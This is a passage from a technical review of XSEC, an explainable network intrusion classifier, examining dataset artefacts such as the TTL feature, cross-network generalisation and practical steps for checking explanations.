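Exact explanations can also change after retraining. Subasi and colleagues obtained different trees from different random seeds. For their neural network, changing the batch size or the training algorithm changed the features that SHAP ranked highest, although accuracy moved by no more than 0.1 percentage points. They therefore advise researchers to move from feature importance to prototypes or counterfactual explanations, which show what would have to be different to change the verdict, but they tested neither alternative. XSEC follows only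 half of this advice, because it classifies with prototypes but gives the analyst a list of important features.

Another candidate is the explainable boosting machine, a GAM that learns its curves with boosted trees. Its score is a sum of separate contributions, so an analyst can see exactly how much each feature added. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared it with other interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets. It was among the best at predicting numbers, but no method was consistently best at classification, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would do best. The study included no black-box models, so it cannot show how interpretable models compare with them. The results suggest that a security team should try several interpretable models on its own data.

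Anyone could train a small decision tree, an explainable boosting machine and XGBoost on the five tasks used to test XSEC in an afternoon. Shreekumar and colleagues have published their data subsets and preprocessing code, and none of the training sets appears to have more than about 16,000 items. For comparison, Tolay trained XGBoost on five million flows in 35 seconds. If the decision tree or the explainable boosting machine matched XSEC, users could get an exact explanation of its scores without prototypes. If XGBoost beat the CNN, XSEC's users would be giving up more accuracy than the published comparison suggests.

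## Using an explanation to check an alert and find dataset artefacts

XSEC's explanations of network flows highly rank a feature that probably identifies machines in the test network rather than attacks. That ranking hardly helps an analyst judge an alert, but it can warn a developer that the classifier may fail on other networks.

### What the time to live measures

Shreekumar and colleagues publish XSEC's explanation for a flow that it correctly classified as an attack. The three highest-ranked features are the absence of packets between 128 and 256 bytes, two incoming packets, and a minimum time to live (TTL) of 254. For a harmless flow that XSEC also classified correctly, the minimum TTL is again among the top three features, with a value of 31. Most harmless flows in the study's data have this value, while attacks typically have higher ones.

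The TTL carries very little information about what a flow does. The sender's operating system sets it to a default, and each hop lowers it by one (Atif and Ali, 2026, *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*). Common defaults are 64 on Linux and Mac, 128 on Windows and 255 on some network hardware. A value of 254 therefore fits a device one hop away that starts at 255, and 31 would fit a starting value of 32.

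Atif and Ali report that different machines generated the harmless traffic and the attacks in NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, which appears to be the source of XSEC's network data. *Combinatorial Optimization based Feature Selection Method* (2019) likewise says that the traffic generator in the original test network had three virtual servers, two for normal traffic and one for attacks. There is some doubt about the details, because the survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) criticises the documentation for not explaining how the attacks were generated. The survey also mentions mislabelled flows and simulation artefacts.

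A rule that flags every flow with a TTL above 142, halfway between 31 and 254, would probably do well on this data. On a company's network, it would flag harmless traffic from equipment that starts its TTL at 255 and miss attacks from ordinary Linux and Windows computers. An attacker could also evade it by changing the starting TTL.

Shreekumar and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern is specific to this dataset, but still present the high rank as a success because the feature separates the two classes. The high rank is a reason to doubt that the classifier's 99.15% accuracy would hold on other data.

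### Removing the artefact

Removing the TTL may not be enough to fix the classifier. Atif and Ali trained XGBoost on flows from one network and tested it on flows from another, using NF-UNSW-NB15-v2 and a Canadian dataset with the same features. They removed suspicious features in three steps.

| Features removed | F1 on the same network | F1 on the other network | Attacks missed on the other network |
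|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum TTL | 0.997 | 0.05 | 97% |
| These and four packet-length features | 0.997 | 0.03 | 99% |
| These and three TCP features | 0.997 | 0.81 | 13% |

The score on the same network hardly changed, so an ordinary test set would not have revealed the problem. Atif and Ali conclude that the information that gives away the label is spread over many features. XSEC's published lists support this concern because they also include the minimum packet length and the longest packet, two of the features Atif and Ali removed.

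Even the best result is far from usable. An F1 score of 0.81 with 13% of attacks missed implies a false positive rate of about 27% on the balanced data. The result is also somewhat optimistic, because Atif and Ali chose the final set of features by its performance on the second network. However, the two datasets contain almost entirely different types of attack, so artefacts are not the only reason for the poor results.

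Sarhan, Layeghy and Portmann (2021) had already warned about such features in *Feature Analysis for Machine Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection*. They analysed six intrusion datasets, including an earlier NetFlow version of UNSW-NB15, and concluded that some features predict attacks unrealistically well and should be left out of training.

### Did LIME and SHAP miss the TTL?

LIME and SHAP ranked the minimum TTL lower, but they were applied to a separate MLP, which may have relied on this feature less than XSEC did.

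In Atif and Ali's results, XGBoost reached an F1 score of 0.997 on the same network without either TTL feature, so a classifier can be very accurate on this data while ignoring the TTL. A faithful explanation of such a classifier would rank the TTL features last.

A high rank for a feature that separates the classes is also weak evidence that an explanation is faithful to the classifier. A routine that ranked features by how well they separate the training data, without using the classifier, would put the TTL near the top even if the classifier never received the TTL as an input.

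LIME's ranks may also be partly due to chance, because its lists for this dataset change a lot from run to run.

One could test how much each network uses the TTL by replacing an attack flow's minimum and maximum TTL with the values from a harmless flow, then running XSEC and the MLP again. The low ranks from LIME and SHAP would be right only if the MLP's output hardly changed. For XSEC, the test would show whether the TTL ranks high because it has a large effect on the output or only because it is in a mask.

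### The two misclassified flows

Shreekumar and colleagues also publish two misclassified flows, a missed attack and a false alarm, which the table lists below the two correctly classified ones.

| True label | XSEC's label | Top three features and their values |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmless | DNS query type 1, TCP flags 0, minimum TTL 31 |
| Attack | Attack | Packets of 128 to 256 bytes 0, incoming packets 2, minimum TTL 254 |
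| Attack | Harmless | DNS query type 0, TCP flags 0, minimum TTL 0 |
| Harmless | Attack | Packets of 128 to 256 bytes 0, incoming packets 2, minimum TTL 254 |

The false alarm and the real attack have the same top three features with the same values, so an analyst who received both alerts could not tell from these features which one to dismiss. The lists differ slightly further down, where the longest packet is 44 bytes in the false alarm and 100 bytes in the attack. However, the explanation does not indicate which length is more suspicious.

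The published data give the missed attack's minimum TTL as 31 in a separate column but as 0 in the explanation. If 31 is correct, the attack probably looked harmless because it had the typical TTL of harmless traffic, which would be a direct result of the artefact. If 0 is correct, the record may be incomplete, because routers discard packets whose TTL reaches 0. Shreekumar and colleagues say that most of this flow's values are 0, which fits an incomplete record, but they attribute the mistake to a low TTL that is typical of harmless flows.

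An analyst would not normally see this explanation, because XSEC raised no alert. A developer who knows the true labels can learn more from such mistakes, but needs more than two of them. XSEC's error rates imply 22 false alarms and 12 missed attacks on the test set. If most of the false alarms had a TTL of 254 and most of the missed attacks had a TTL of 31, the TTL would be the likely cause of the errors. The developer could check this in a few minutes by listing the 34 TTL values.

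### Imperfect explanations can still reveal artefacts

Developers can also find artefacts with post-hoc explanation methods. Nadeem and colleagues demonstrate this with SHAP and LIME on CTU-13, a dataset of network flows from computers infected with real malware and from uninfected ones. They trained a boosted-tree model and explained 140 of its classifications.

SHAP showed that the model relied heavily on a flow's start time and source port. Neither should indicate malware. Moving the start of one flow back by four weeks changed the verdict from malicious (65% probability) to harmless (94% probability). The source port is usually arbitrary, but the infected virtual machines in CTU-13 used only a small range of ports.

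Nadeem and colleagues then retrained the model without these two features. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each class, fell from 86.4% to 74.4%. A small decision tree's balanced accuracy fell from 83.6% to 58.1%, not much better than guessing. They call this an improvement because the higher scores would not have carried over to real traffic. That is reasonable, but they would need to test the retrained models on a second network to show that the models work better there.

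SHAP and LIME disagreed on about a quarter of the top three features for these flows. An explanation method can therefore be too unreliable to justify a single verdict but still reveal a feature that the model uses repeatedly. The decision tree revealed the same two features without any post-hoc method.

Feature scores alone did not explain the model's mistakes. In one false alarm, SHAP gave high scores to the connection's state and the 186 bytes sent by the source. The reason was clear only from the training data, where these values occurred almost exclusively in malicious flows. In one missed attack, the most important feature was port 3389, which is used for remote desktop connections. Attackers often target this port, but most of the computers using it in the training data were harmless.

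Warnecke and colleagues found artefacts in all four security tasks they examined, using post-hoc methods whose flaws they had measured in detail. For example, their PDF malware classifier used the number of US-letter-sized boxes in a document, which has no obvious connection with malware. Their explanations of harmless Android apps highlighted features such as a touchscreen, which malicious apps often have too.

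XSEC makes this search easier, because a developer can look for suspicious features in its fixed masks instead of collecting explanations for many flows.

### What people gain from explanations

Shreekumar and colleagues report no user study, so there is no evidence yet that XSEC helps analysts make better or faster decisions. User studies are often missing in this field, and Nadeem and colleagues report that those that exist have a median of only eight participants. They also warn that authors who discuss only a few successful examples may be choosing them selectively. Shreekumar and colleagues partly avoid this problem by including two mistakes among their examples.

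The available studies suggest that analysts need more than a list of features. El-Mahmoud and colleagues cite interviews with security practitioners by Mink and colleagues (2023), and other work, to argue that explanations have to help people verify an alert, investigate it and decide what to do next. An alert that lists a TTL of 254 helps little with these tasks. Explanations also take time to learn. Nadeem and colleagues mention that analysts took up to a full day to get used to a fairly simple tool that plots errors and lists the strongest anomalies.

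Rajhans found that style alone can sway practitioners, so a study of XSEC would have to separate the effects of an explanation's content and its presentation.

For prototypes, most of the research with users concerns images. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) propose a way to test them with people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They divide interpretability into three questions:

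- Can a person recognise what the prototype shows?
- Does the matching part of the new image show the same thing?
- Can a person follow how the matches lead to the decision?

In the first experiment, participants saw pairs of prototypes from different methods and picked the one they found easier to interpret. Davoodi and colleagues prefer such comparisons to detailed rating scales because people disagree about what each point on a scale means. They also replaced ProtoPNet's rectangles with outlines of the area that matched. Some rectangles had included part of the bird although the network had matched only the background.

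A similar test of XSEC would need analysts, because judging whether two network flows are alike takes training, whereas anyone can recognise a bird's wing. The analysts could receive a mixture of real attacks and false alarms with one of four displays: the label alone, XSEC's feature list, the list from another flow with the same label, or the most similar training flows. If the list from another flow helped as much as the correct one, the analysts would be benefiting from general information about attacks rather than from an explanation of the alert.

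### How to act on an explanation

The first four steps are for the analyst and the last two for the developer.

1. Look at the values as well as the names of the features, and ask whether an attacker's actions would produce them. Hundreds of failed log-ins describe behaviour, while a TTL of 254 mostly describes equipment.
2. Check evidence that the classifier did not use, such as the role of the two computers, the packets themselves and other alerts. If the listed features have no clear connection with an attack, base the decision on this evidence.
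3. Find out how common the listed values are on your own network. If half of all harmless flows there have a TTL of 254, that value is no reason for alarm, whatever the training data contained.
4. Replace a suspicious value with one from a real harmless flow and run the classifier again. Change related features together, such as the minimum and maximum TTL, so that the flow remains possible. If the verdict changes, report the feature to the developer.
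5. Retrain the classifier without the feature and test it on data from another network, looking at false alarms as well as missed attacks. Zhao, Boffa and colleagues automate this with ShortcutCatcher, which uses explanations and a second dataset to find such features and remove them one round at a time. BiasSeeker, the tool in *Bias in the Shadows* (2026), looks for them in the traffic data itself, so a developer can use it before training a classifier.
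6. Repeat the previous step until the results on the second network stop improving, then run a final test on a third. By that point, the second network has influenced the choice of features and can no longer give an independent result.
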